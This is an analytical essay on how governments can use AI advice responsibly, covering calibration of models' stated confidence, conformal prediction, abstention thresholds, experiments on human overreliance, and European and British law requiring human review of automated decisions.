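| Principle | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Empower individuals | A lockdown that starts automatically when a forecast passes a set number | How uncertain a forecast must be before the minister has to seek a second opinion |
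| Be socially anchored | Weights that only the supplier knows or can change | Whether parliament, the cabinet or a regulator sets them |
| Encourage learning | Deleting the forecast once the decision is made | How much improvement would count as success |
| Self-restraint | A new rule for every exception | Who decides that the rules have become too detailed |

The principles have no threshold for action, no test of success and no body to enforce them. An agency could therefore tell its staff to "use your judgement", give them no time to do so, and still claim to empower them.

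Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger say at the outset that they do not offer a detailed blueprint. Kirkus Reviews (2023) warned that anyone expecting a one-size-fits-all model of regulation would be disappointed, and a German newspaper critic found it somewhat abstract how flexible guardrails would work in practice. Bryson was more enthusiastic in *Science*, and the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, quotes her as never having encountered "so much clarity about the full context of governance". Both judgements seem fair, because the book shows many places where a society can influence a decision but gives an agency little help in choosing among them.

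The principles also do not guarantee fewer errors. When a system is accurate, as in the earlier example of benefit claims, overrides can add more mistakes than they remove. The principle of learning might help, because officials could get better at judging when to override the system. But they would need to find out how their overrides turned out, and many offices do not collect that information.

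### Incomplete information and irreversible choices

Chapter 5 deals with doubt, and its title names two problems that make each other worse, incomplete information and irreversibility. Missing information may arrive a month later, but it is useless if nobody can change the decision by then.

An invented example shows how much this can matter when the information comes from an AI. A minister is thinking of closing local benefit offices because an AI system forecasts that claimants will move online. If the forecast is right, closing them gains 10 units. If it is wrong, the loss is 20 units if she has sold the buildings, but 2 if she has closed them only temporarily and can reopen them. These figures leave out the cost of maintaining empty buildings.

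Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is right. Selling the buildings makes sense only if 10*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two-thirds. Temporary closure makes sense if 10*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), so *p* need only be above one-sixth.

Now suppose the system reports 70% confidence but the true probability is 60%:

| | Expected value at the stated 70% | Expected value at the true 60% |
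|---|---|---|
| Sell the buildings | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Close them temporarily | +6.4 | +5.2 |

Because the system is overconfident, the sale is a mistake, but temporary closure is still worthwhile. A reversible decision therefore protects the minister even if she never notices the overconfidence. This is a considerable advantage over safeguards that depend on her spotting bad advice, which people seem to find especially difficult when a question is hard.

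Some choices cannot be made reversible, and waiting can be irreversible too. Britain could not recover the week it lost before its first lockdown. Reversibility can also harm the people a decision affects. A family that receives a disability benefit needs to know that the agency will not withdraw it next month because a new model scores them differently. In Mayer-Schönberger's flight example, the traveller, not the airline, has the right to cancel. By analogy, it should often be easier for a citizen to reopen a decision than for the state to do so.

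### Flexible rules and fixed rules

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger distrust the kind of concrete rule that some critics want. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), they warn against rushing to address a few obvious goals. They would rather rebuild regulatory institutions to constantly observe, learn and adjust. Their case is strongest for poorly understood problems, because a detailed rule written too early can preserve its authors' mistakes.

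Gasser had defended letting regulators take different approaches two years earlier, in an essay for *Foreign Policy*. According to the summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation* (2024), he sees experimentation as the right strategy as long as regulators can learn from one another. He concedes that differing rules raise transaction costs, but he thinks critics who object to them on behalf of the world's consumers are partly self-serving.

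Mayer-Schönberger also complained to Boye's audience that the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, deals almost entirely with who has the power to use data. He and Gasser consider a focus on data at best dangerously incomplete, because AI's main promise is to improve decisions. The EU's AI Act is harder for them to criticize because it covers some uses of AI in decisions. It lists high-risk uses in advance, which looks like the early fixing of goals they warn against, but the European Commission can amend the list.

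Flexible rules also have drawbacks. A claimant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know which rules applied on the day the agency refused her. An agency under pressure can drop an inconvenient safeguard and describe the change as learning. Even genuine learning requires some stability, because an office that changes its procedure every month cannot tell which version reduced its errors. It could instead keep a rule fixed for a year, publish the results and then decide whether to revise it.

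That would suit a benefits office with thousands of similar cases. It would help a cabinet much less, since it may never face the same lockdown decision twice. The argument for flexibility is therefore somewhat weaker for policy decisions. Officials understand these problems least, which is the reason for keeping the rules adjustable, but they also get the fewest chances to learn how to adjust them.

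### Freedom to depart and the need to bind the state

Mayer-Schönberger believes that individuals should always be able to decide for themselves, even against the guidelines. This is easiest to accept when the decision-maker bears most of the consequences, as when someone ignores the sugar content on a chocolate wrapper. An official who ignores a guardrail imposes the consequences on other people, backed by state power. Constitutions therefore set some limits that officials may not override. For example, the police may not lock someone up without legal grounds, even if an officer thinks it would be sensible.

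Software could prevent a caseworker from stopping a benefit until the claimant has received notice and had time to reply. It would constrain the caseworker like the speed-limit chip that Mayer-Schönberger dislikes, but it would also protect the claimant against the state. Bryson, like Mayer-Schönberger, objects to such constraints, and thinks it is very bad that corporations, and sometimes governments, increasingly set limits that are "both digital and inflexible". But this software would enforce a duty that a legislature can debate and a court can interpret. Social anchoring counts in favour of the software and individual empowerment against it, and the principles do not settle which should prevail.

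Self-restraint helps somewhat. The notes to chapter 7 cite *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the US Supreme Court established that courts may refuse to apply unconstitutional laws. They also cite writing on why judges should use their power sparingly. But such restraint is largely voluntary, and the governments that most need limits are unlikely to restrain themselves.

A more workable approach is to separate an official's judgement of the evidence from her duties to the public. She would be free to accept or reject an AI's advice, but she could not skip a hearing, withhold her reasons or conceal the advice. The minister in the earlier example could dismiss the forecast of 9,000 admissions, but could not hide it from parliament.

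## Making the AI state how uncertain it is

The forecast of 9,000 hospital admissions in the earlier example was a single number, so the minister could not tell whether it was reliable or little better than a guess. An agency can require an AI system to report its uncertainty along with its answer. The system might give a probability, a range or a set of possible answers, or it might decline to answer and pass the case to a person. These methods depend on the reported uncertainty being accurate, which an agency can often test against its own records. They also depend on how officials use it, and the experiments on that are less encouraging.

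### Checking probabilities and ranges

An agency can check calibration by grouping past predictions by their stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with how often its predictions came true. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues did this for research mathematics in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick unsolved problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and recorded the stated chance for each. After they removed problems that were badly posed or already solved, 87 remained.

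| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) |

The model solved nine open problems, but the chances of success it stated implied it would solve about 54. Averaged over all the problems, the gap between its stated and observed success rates was 51 percentage points.

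The order of the scores was more useful than their exact values. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by luck. An agency could use scores like these to decide which files to check first. It could also replace the scores with rates based on past results. If claims scored at 90% have turned out to be eligible only 75% of the time, the caseworker's screen can show 75%.

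Relabelling scores cannot fix them if they rank cases in the wrong order. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), an older model, GPT-4.1, predicted how likely learners were to get each step of their work right. Its probabilities were too high by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 points when it had more context. They were also almost unrelated to how the learners did, so no relabelling would have made them informative.

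A small sample can hide serious overconfidence. If an agency checks 100 past claims in which a system had 80% confidence, finding that anywhere between about 72% and 88% were correct is consistent with perfect calibration. With only 20 claims, that range widens to about 62% to 98%, so the check would detect only the worst overconfidence.

When the AI gives ranges, the agency counts how often the true figure fell inside them. About 90 of every 100 ranges given at 90% confidence should contain the true figure. The width of a range also matters, because a forecast of between 0 and 50,000 admissions would nearly always be right but would not help a minister.

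### How well calibrated language models are

Many commercial language models do not give users access to their internal probabilities, but anyone can ask a model to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some questions had answers the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

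The models were graded by Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that says 80% scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so confident errors are penalized heavily. Someone who guesses at random among four options and says 25% each time can expect to score 0.1875.

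Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, even though it was one of the newest Google models tested. Within each generation, the larger model was better calibrated, so an agency that switches to a smaller model to save money may get less reliable confidence scores as well as less accurate answers.

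All these models now have successors, and results on mathematics and trivia do not show how well any model is calibrated on benefit claims. Khaitan and colleagues' model was far more overconfident than the best ones in *ConfidenceBench*, though it was predicting whether it could solve a research problem, which is much harder to judge. An agency therefore has to run the check on its own cases and repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

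### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a shortlist that contains the right answer as often as the user chooses. For example, an agency whose model sorts claims into eight types of benefit could use it to produce shortlists that include the right type 90% of the time.

The agency takes 999 past claims whose correct type it knows and that the model did not see in training. For each claim, it calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct type, so a probability of 70% gives an error score of 0.3. The agency then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the 900th as its cut-off.

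If the cut-off is 0.85, the shortlist for a new claim includes every type that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives 62% to disability benefit, 25% to carer's benefit and little to anything else, the official sees those two. If it gives 97% to disability benefit, she sees only that. A longer list means the model is less certain.

The agency uses the 900th score because the new claim brings the total to 1,000. If the new claim resembles the old ones, its error score is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the 900 smallest. In general, with *n* past cases and a target of 1 − *α*, the agency takes the score ranked (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. This works even if the model's own probabilities are not calibrated, but poor probabilities make the shortlists longer.

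The guarantee covers the average over many claims, but people sometimes misread it as applying to the individual case (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*). Suppose shortlists contain the right answer for 95% of 800 routine claims but only 70% of 200 claims from people with unusual work histories. The overall rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, as promised, but the second group gets a much worse service. The agency can set a separate cut-off for each group if it has enough past cases from each.

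The method also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. More precisely, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in the eligibility rules or a recession that brings in different claimants breaks this assumption, and the 90% figure no longer holds. Some versions of the method adjust the cut-off as errors are discovered, but they help only if the agency learns of its errors quickly.

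The formula is difficult to use for policy decisions with few past cases. With a 90% target and fewer than nine past cases, the required rank is higher than the number of scores available, so the only valid shortlist contains every possible answer. A cabinet that has imposed only one lockdown before would have too few cases to narrow the list.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether shortlists help people. In the main experiment, 450 online participants named objects in briefly shown photographs, identified the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences. They had either no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

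On all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than those without help and those who always saw three answers. On the emotion task, for example, they got 59.1% right, against 55.4% for those who always saw three answers. But the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time. People with conformal sets did better than the model alone on the photographs, but on the other two tasks they would have done better by always accepting its top answer. The trial hid the model's ranking, and a shortlist alone does not show which answer is most likely.

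If a claim can only be eligible or ineligible, a shortlist with both answers gives the official no advice, so the system has in effect abstained.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

An agency can also have the system abstain by passing a case to a person when its confidence is too low. The threshold depends on costs. Suppose that a wrong decision costs 1,000, a review costs 50 in staff time, and reviewers get 8% of cases wrong. If *p* is the system's confidence, letting its answer stand has an expected cost of 1,000(1 − *p*), while passing the case to a person has an expected cost of 50 + 0.08 × 1,000 = 130. The system should therefore pass a case to a person when 1,000(1 − *p*) is more than 130, or equivalently, when its confidence is below 87%.

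This reasoning fails if people also do worse on the hard cases. The 8% error rate is an average over all cases, but reviewers will see only those the system is unsure about. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 claims are straightforward and reviewers get 2.5% of them wrong, while the other 200 are hard and they get 30% wrong. That makes 20 + 60 = 80 errors, or 8% overall. If the system sends reviewers only hard claims, the expected cost of each is 50 + 0.30 × 1,000 = 350, and the threshold should be 65%. With the threshold at 87%, a hard claim on which the system is 80% confident goes to a reviewer at an expected cost of 350, even though the expected cost of using the system's answer is only 200.

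People and models seem to struggle with the same cases. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, participants without help were less accurate on the items for which the model produced longer lists. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence advice but did not improve their decisions, because people also found the low-confidence cases difficult.

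An agency should therefore measure its reviewers' error rate on the cases the system would pass to them, rather than on a random sample. It could also give reviewers information or tools the system lacks. For example, a caseworker who can phone a claimant about a missing document may do well on a case that is very hard to decide from the file alone.

The rule also depends on the system's stated confidence matching how often it is right. If it reports 90% confidence on claims it gets right only 70% of the time, it will decide them itself at an expected cost of 300 each, when by the original figures a reviewer would have cost 130. Using a single threshold for refusals and payments is also crude, because a wrongful refusal can do more harm than a wrongful payment. The agency might have the system send a reviewer every refusal that isn't close to certain.

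Language models vary greatly in how readily they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge with a score that rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and is unaffected by refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score, 67, and gets 79% of questions right, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and gives neither a right nor a wrong answer to the other 9%. It therefore answers wrongly on more than half of the questions it does not get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon that figure is only 4%. The much smaller LFM3-1.7B is close at 8%, so a low rate does not show that a model knows a lot. An agency that sets its own threshold has to decide how many unanswered questions it will accept in return for fewer wrong answers.

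### Whether people make better decisions

An AI that states its doubt in plain words can reduce overreliance. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the people had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time and got 72.8% of the questions right. The group that saw no such phrases agreed with it 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% right. People with no AI, who could still search the web, got 74.2% right.

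The researchers attached the hedges at random, so a hedge did not show which answers were wrong. People in the hedged group also did better on wrong answers without a hedge, which suggests that the phrases worked as a general warning. Within this group, a hedge lowered overreliance from about 56% to 48% and raised underreliance from about 8% to 11%. If the same changes applied elsewhere, adding hedges at random would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. The exact threshold is unreliable, because these figures come from an exploratory analysis and people did no worse on right answers in the comparison between groups. But many government systems are more accurate than that, and they would need to hedge mainly their wrong answers.

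Small differences in wording matter. Kim and colleagues found a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant, when the AI used impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but". In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". Every figure is a multiple of four, so each phrase was probably tested on only about 25 responses. Even so, an agency would be unwise to let a model choose how to express 80% confidence in words.

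When an AI doesn't state how uncertain it is, people are bad at telling which answers to doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. The models' internal confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. The judgments of people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only about 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. People were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A civil servant who asks for a fuller briefing may therefore trust it more without being better able to judge whether it is right.

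Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by selecting the responses in which the two already matched. People's estimates became better calibrated and they got better at spotting doubtful answers, but they did not answer more questions correctly. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

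This is a serious problem when officials rely too much on the AI because they are unsure themselves. An official who doesn't know the answer still won't know it after the screen shows "55% confident". The warning may have helped participants in Kim and colleagues' study because they could look things up. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study had only their own knowledge and the model's response.

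Showing people how uncertain an AI is does not always make them more accurate, even when they can check its answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions, web search and AI answers that were wrong half the time in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

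Some of the displays backfired. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw a score for each step clicked on the sources 32% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty display, and they also searched the web less. They may have treated the scores as a check already done for them. The scores came from an older model, GPT-4o mini, and the researchers deliberately did not select for accurate ones. The results are therefore a fair test of what happens when an agency displays whatever confidence its model produces, but they provide little evidence about what well-calibrated scores could do.

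There is less evidence from workplaces. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that people using a prototype for planning nurses' shifts were less confident in their decisions when its forecasts showed uncertainty. Also showing them the record of past forecasts did not significantly change this. Their confidence was not related to how well they did the task, so being less confident was not necessarily bad.

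Officials may pay more attention to a system's record than to its stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin in which people's acceptance of a model's advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the model's stated confidence. The same review mentions that explanations of AI output can make people accept more advice without achieving more than confidence scores do. A benefits office might therefore achieve more by telling caseworkers each month which of the system's scores proved wrong than by adding a confidence percentage to every file.

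Stated confidence could also change who gets blamed for a mistake. If the file shows a confidence score of only 55%, a caseworker who wrongly overrides the system can point to that number. If it shows 95%, overriding is riskier for her than it would be with no score. None of these experiments tested this, but it is another reason to worry about overconfident scores, because they would discourage overrides that the public needs.

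### Whether admitting uncertainty costs public trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They tested whether people lose trust in figures presented as uncertain, as a government might fear. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. A vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more.

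These experiments concerned facts and statistics rather than AI forecasts. In Kim and colleagues' study, which is closer to a government chatbot, hedged answers did not change how trustworthy people thought the AI was. First-person hedges made people less willing to use it, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 without hedges. Impersonal phrases did not have this effect, but they also reduced overreliance less.

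People can reasonably be somewhat less willing to rely on a system that is wrong half the time. For public forecasts, the two studies together suggest giving a numerical range, which reduces trust only slightly and is more informative than a general disclaimer. Neither study followed people until a forecast failed. A government that predicted 9,000 admissions and got 12,000 might well lose more trust than one that had predicted 7,000 to 13,000, but this is a guess.

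### What the stated uncertainty leaves out

A system can only give probabilities for events that its design includes. Suppose it forecasts 8,000 to 10,000 hospital admissions with 90% confidence, and that figure is correct as long as no new variant of the virus appears. If there is a 20% chance of a variant that would push admissions well above 10,000, the chance that the range holds is 0.8 × 90% = 72%. The system still reports 90%, because its design doesn't include new variants. A calibration check on earlier months would not reveal the problem if no variant appeared in them.

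The 20% is also invented, and in a real epidemic nobody may be able to supply a credible figure. Nordström notes that more facts will not necessarily reduce uncertainty about what is possible, or about where a problem begins and ends. Gude's lockdown system estimated deaths but neglected schooling, and a minister could not have learned how much that omission mattered from a range around the estimated deaths.

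Other methods exist for planning under deep uncertainty, but the office that supplies the forecast can at least list the main omissions next to the range. A minister who reads "90%, assuming no new variant and not counting the effects on schools" then knows to ask her advisers about new variants and schools. The list can include only the omissions that somebody has thought of.

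## Requiring a human to review each decision

An AI's stated confidence is useful only if somebody acts on it, so many laws require a person to review the AI's output or make the final decision. Human review is probably the most common legal safeguard on AI in government. It depends on the reviewer recognising a bad output, which people seem to find hardest when they do not know the answer themselves.

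### What the rules ask for

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the policy scholar Ben Green (2022) collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two kinds of disputed risk score in the United States. He sorted them by the kind of human oversight they call for.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
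|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive that a human must make the final decision in high-impact cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

All 20 documents in the "solely" group are laws or bills, and 12 of them let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. Most documents in the group that stresses discretion are American. The company behind COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, tells staff to override the score when their professional judgement warrants it. None of the seven documents that call for "meaningful" human input defines it precisely. Together, they suggest that the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand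 how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm.

Green searched for these documents instead of drawing a sample, so the counts are better evidence of which approaches exist than of how common each one is.

### European law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining automated decision-making* that refusing someone a social benefit counts as a legal effect. Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, so it does not apply to a minister's decision to order a lockdown based on a forecast.

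There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Public agencies will mostly need the third. A parliament can let a benefits office automate its refusals, but the law must include safeguards, among them the claimant's right to give her side, to challenge the result and to have a human step in.

An agency cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve" on every file, because guidance from European data protection authorities requires human review to be more than a token gesture. The case is harder when a human decides but nearly always follows a score. The Court of Justice of the EU considered this situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman known as OQ had failed to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but would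 not reveal how it weighted the factors behind it. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

The court disagreed. Because a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", it held that producing the score was itself an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted, the court reasoned, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person affected objects.

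The ruling depends on evidence about how people use a score, as Verfassungsblog (2023) emphasises. Having a person make the final decision is therefore not enough if that person almost always follows the score. The same reasoning could apply to a tax authority that sends fraud scores to a benefits office, but the court ruled only on credit scores and did not say how often the recipient must follow a score before the score counts as a decision.

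Regulators have enforced Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 as one of the two legal grounds. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber said it would appeal.

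The EU may soon amend the GDPR. The member states agreed a common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations still lay ahead (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore remains in force as the court interpreted it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, whose duties are being phased in, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias". A separate article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

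Few laws acknowledge the problem so openly, but awareness may not solve it. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. It is also unclear which systems the duty covers. Mark and Morison (2025) note in *Governing AI Decision-Making* that whether a system counts as high-risk under the AI Act depends partly on its role in decisions. An agency that describes a score as mere preparation for a decision may therefore face fewer duties, even if its staff follow the score almost every time.

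### British law

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its limits on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. An agency may now make most of its significant decisions by solely automated means if it informs people, lets them respond, and lets them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that the government called this a "more permissive framework".

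Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. An agency that relies on such data needs either the person's explicit consent or a legal or contractual basis combined with a substantial public interest. Decisions about disability benefits depend heavily on health records, so the restriction still matters where mistakes can do great harm.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It does not define "meaningful", but requires agencies to consider how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). Ministers can decide whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular cases through regulations that Parliament must approve. The police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security, provided a human meaningfully reconsiders the decision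 as soon as practicable.

The test for the intelligence services is weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an analyst could intervene but never does, the decisions would not count as entirely automated.

More detail should come from the ICO, the data protection regulator. Its draft guidance, *What is ADM?*, gives the example of a hospital using an algorithm to sort incoming patients by urgency. If staff follow the categories without meaningful involvement, the hospital is making automated decisions. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the final guidance as forthcoming.

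The ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Its inquiry into recruitment, as summarised by Inside Privacy, found that many employers described their tools as decision support when in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. This finding is about employers, but government departments may make the same mistake.

An unexpected benefit of the British change could be fewer nominal reviewers. When the law forbids automation by default, an agency has a reason to add one and claim that a human decides. That reason is weaker if the agency may automate openly, though it would still be strong for decisions that use health data.

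### How review can add errors

The earlier example of benefit claims showed that a reviewer can do worse than blind acceptance. For a decision with two possible answers, the error rate after review is:

final error = (share the AI gets wrong × overreliance) + (share the AI gets right × underreliance)

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer accepts 70% of its wrong outputs and rejects 5% of its right ones. The final error rate is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 11.5%, compared with 10% for the AI alone. Review reduces errors here only if she rejects fewer than about 3.3% of the right outputs.

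Counting overrides gives the same result. In 1,000 cases she overrides the AI 75 times, correcting 30 errors but creating 45, so only 40% of her overrides are right. With two possible answers, review reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. With more than two, she can replace one wrong answer with another, so the figures would be worse.

Even successful review may prevent few errors. If the reviewer's underreliance fell to 3%, the final error rate would be 9.7%, or three fewer errors per 1,000 cases than without review. At the cost of 50 per review assumed earlier, the agency would spend 50,000 to prevent those three errors. It might do better to have staff review only certain cases.

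Now suppose the reviewer has no idea which outputs are wrong, but overrides one in ten at random because her manager expects her to use her judgement. Her overreliance is 90%, her underreliance is 10%, and the final error rate rises to 18%. A duty to review therefore does nothing by itself about overreliance that comes from uncertainty, because it doesn't give the reviewer the knowledge she lacks.

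Green applies the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation" to government agencies. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, Green argues, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions, even though checking a prediction can be harder than making one.

### What override rates show

In practice, officials in some systems rarely disagree with the algorithm. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon. The reasons given for leaving results unchanged included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi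 to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. The research organisation AlgorithmWatch reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with it 3.2% of the time.

These rates could result from rubber-stamping or from an accurate system. If an algorithm is right 99.5% of the time, a perfect reviewer would override it in one case in 200. To interpret an override rate, we need to know how often the system is wrong.

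When we know the system's error rate, we can calculate the lowest possible overreliance by assuming that every override corrects an error. For example, if 10% of outputs are wrong and staff override 3.2% of all outputs, they catch at most 32% of the errors, so their overreliance is at least 68%.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Lowest possible overreliance with 1% overrides | Lowest possible overreliance with 3.2% overrides |
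|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 0% |
| 5% | 80% | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 68% |
| 20% | 95% | 84% |

Actual overreliance is higher if some of the overrides are mistaken. The Polish algorithm assigned people to groups after a short interview, so it seems unlikely to have been right 99% of the time. The job centre figure therefore suggests that many bad results got through. The Catalan figure is harder to interpret, because a high-risk rating is not proved wrong when the prisoner does not reoffend.

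A high override rate doesn't show that human review is reducing errors either. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 claims with a system that is wrong on 100 of them, and each office overrides it 50 times. If every override in the first office corrects an error and every override in the second is a mistake, the first ends up with 50 errors and the second with 150. An agency could tell whether its overrides are correcting errors or adding them by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the AI's output.

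Green reports that some official guidance treats a reviewer's very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is solely automated. This makes sense as a test of who really decides, which is also what the EU court asked about SCHUFA, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. An office that set a quota of overrides to satisfy the guidance could end up with the random overrides described above.

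Few agencies publish enough information to settle the matter. Mark and Morison note that details of how governments use and oversee particular systems are hard to get.

### Police and judges

London's police tested live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and officers judged each match before anyone approached the person. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the trials, in which the system produced 42 matches that they could analyse. Officers considered 26 of them credible. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 had been misidentified.

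The officers thus believed 62% of the matches, though only 19% proved correct. Green cites this threefold overestimate as evidence that police follow bad advice even when their task is to check it. But the officers also rejected 16 matches. If those were all wrong, which nobody confirmed, review raised the share of correct matches from 19% overall to 36% among the people the police stopped. Even so, most of the people they stopped had been misidentified.

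American judges often have the opposite problem. They regularly depart from the risk scores they use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently detain people whom the algorithm recommended for release. Some studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

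Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. The scores influenced judges' sentences, but judges often departed from them, particularly to show leniency to young defendants, whom the algorithm tends to rate as high-risk. Using the scores did not detectably reduce imprisonment or improve public safety. According to Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, if judges had strictly followed the scores, imprisonment would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences.

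This makes it hard to count overrides as errors. The algorithm predicted reoffending, and young people do reoffend more. But the judges may have thought that youth makes a person less blameworthy, and a prediction of reoffending can't show whether they were right. Green's examples of detention are harder to defend this way, and harsher treatment of Black defendants with equal scores is indefensible.

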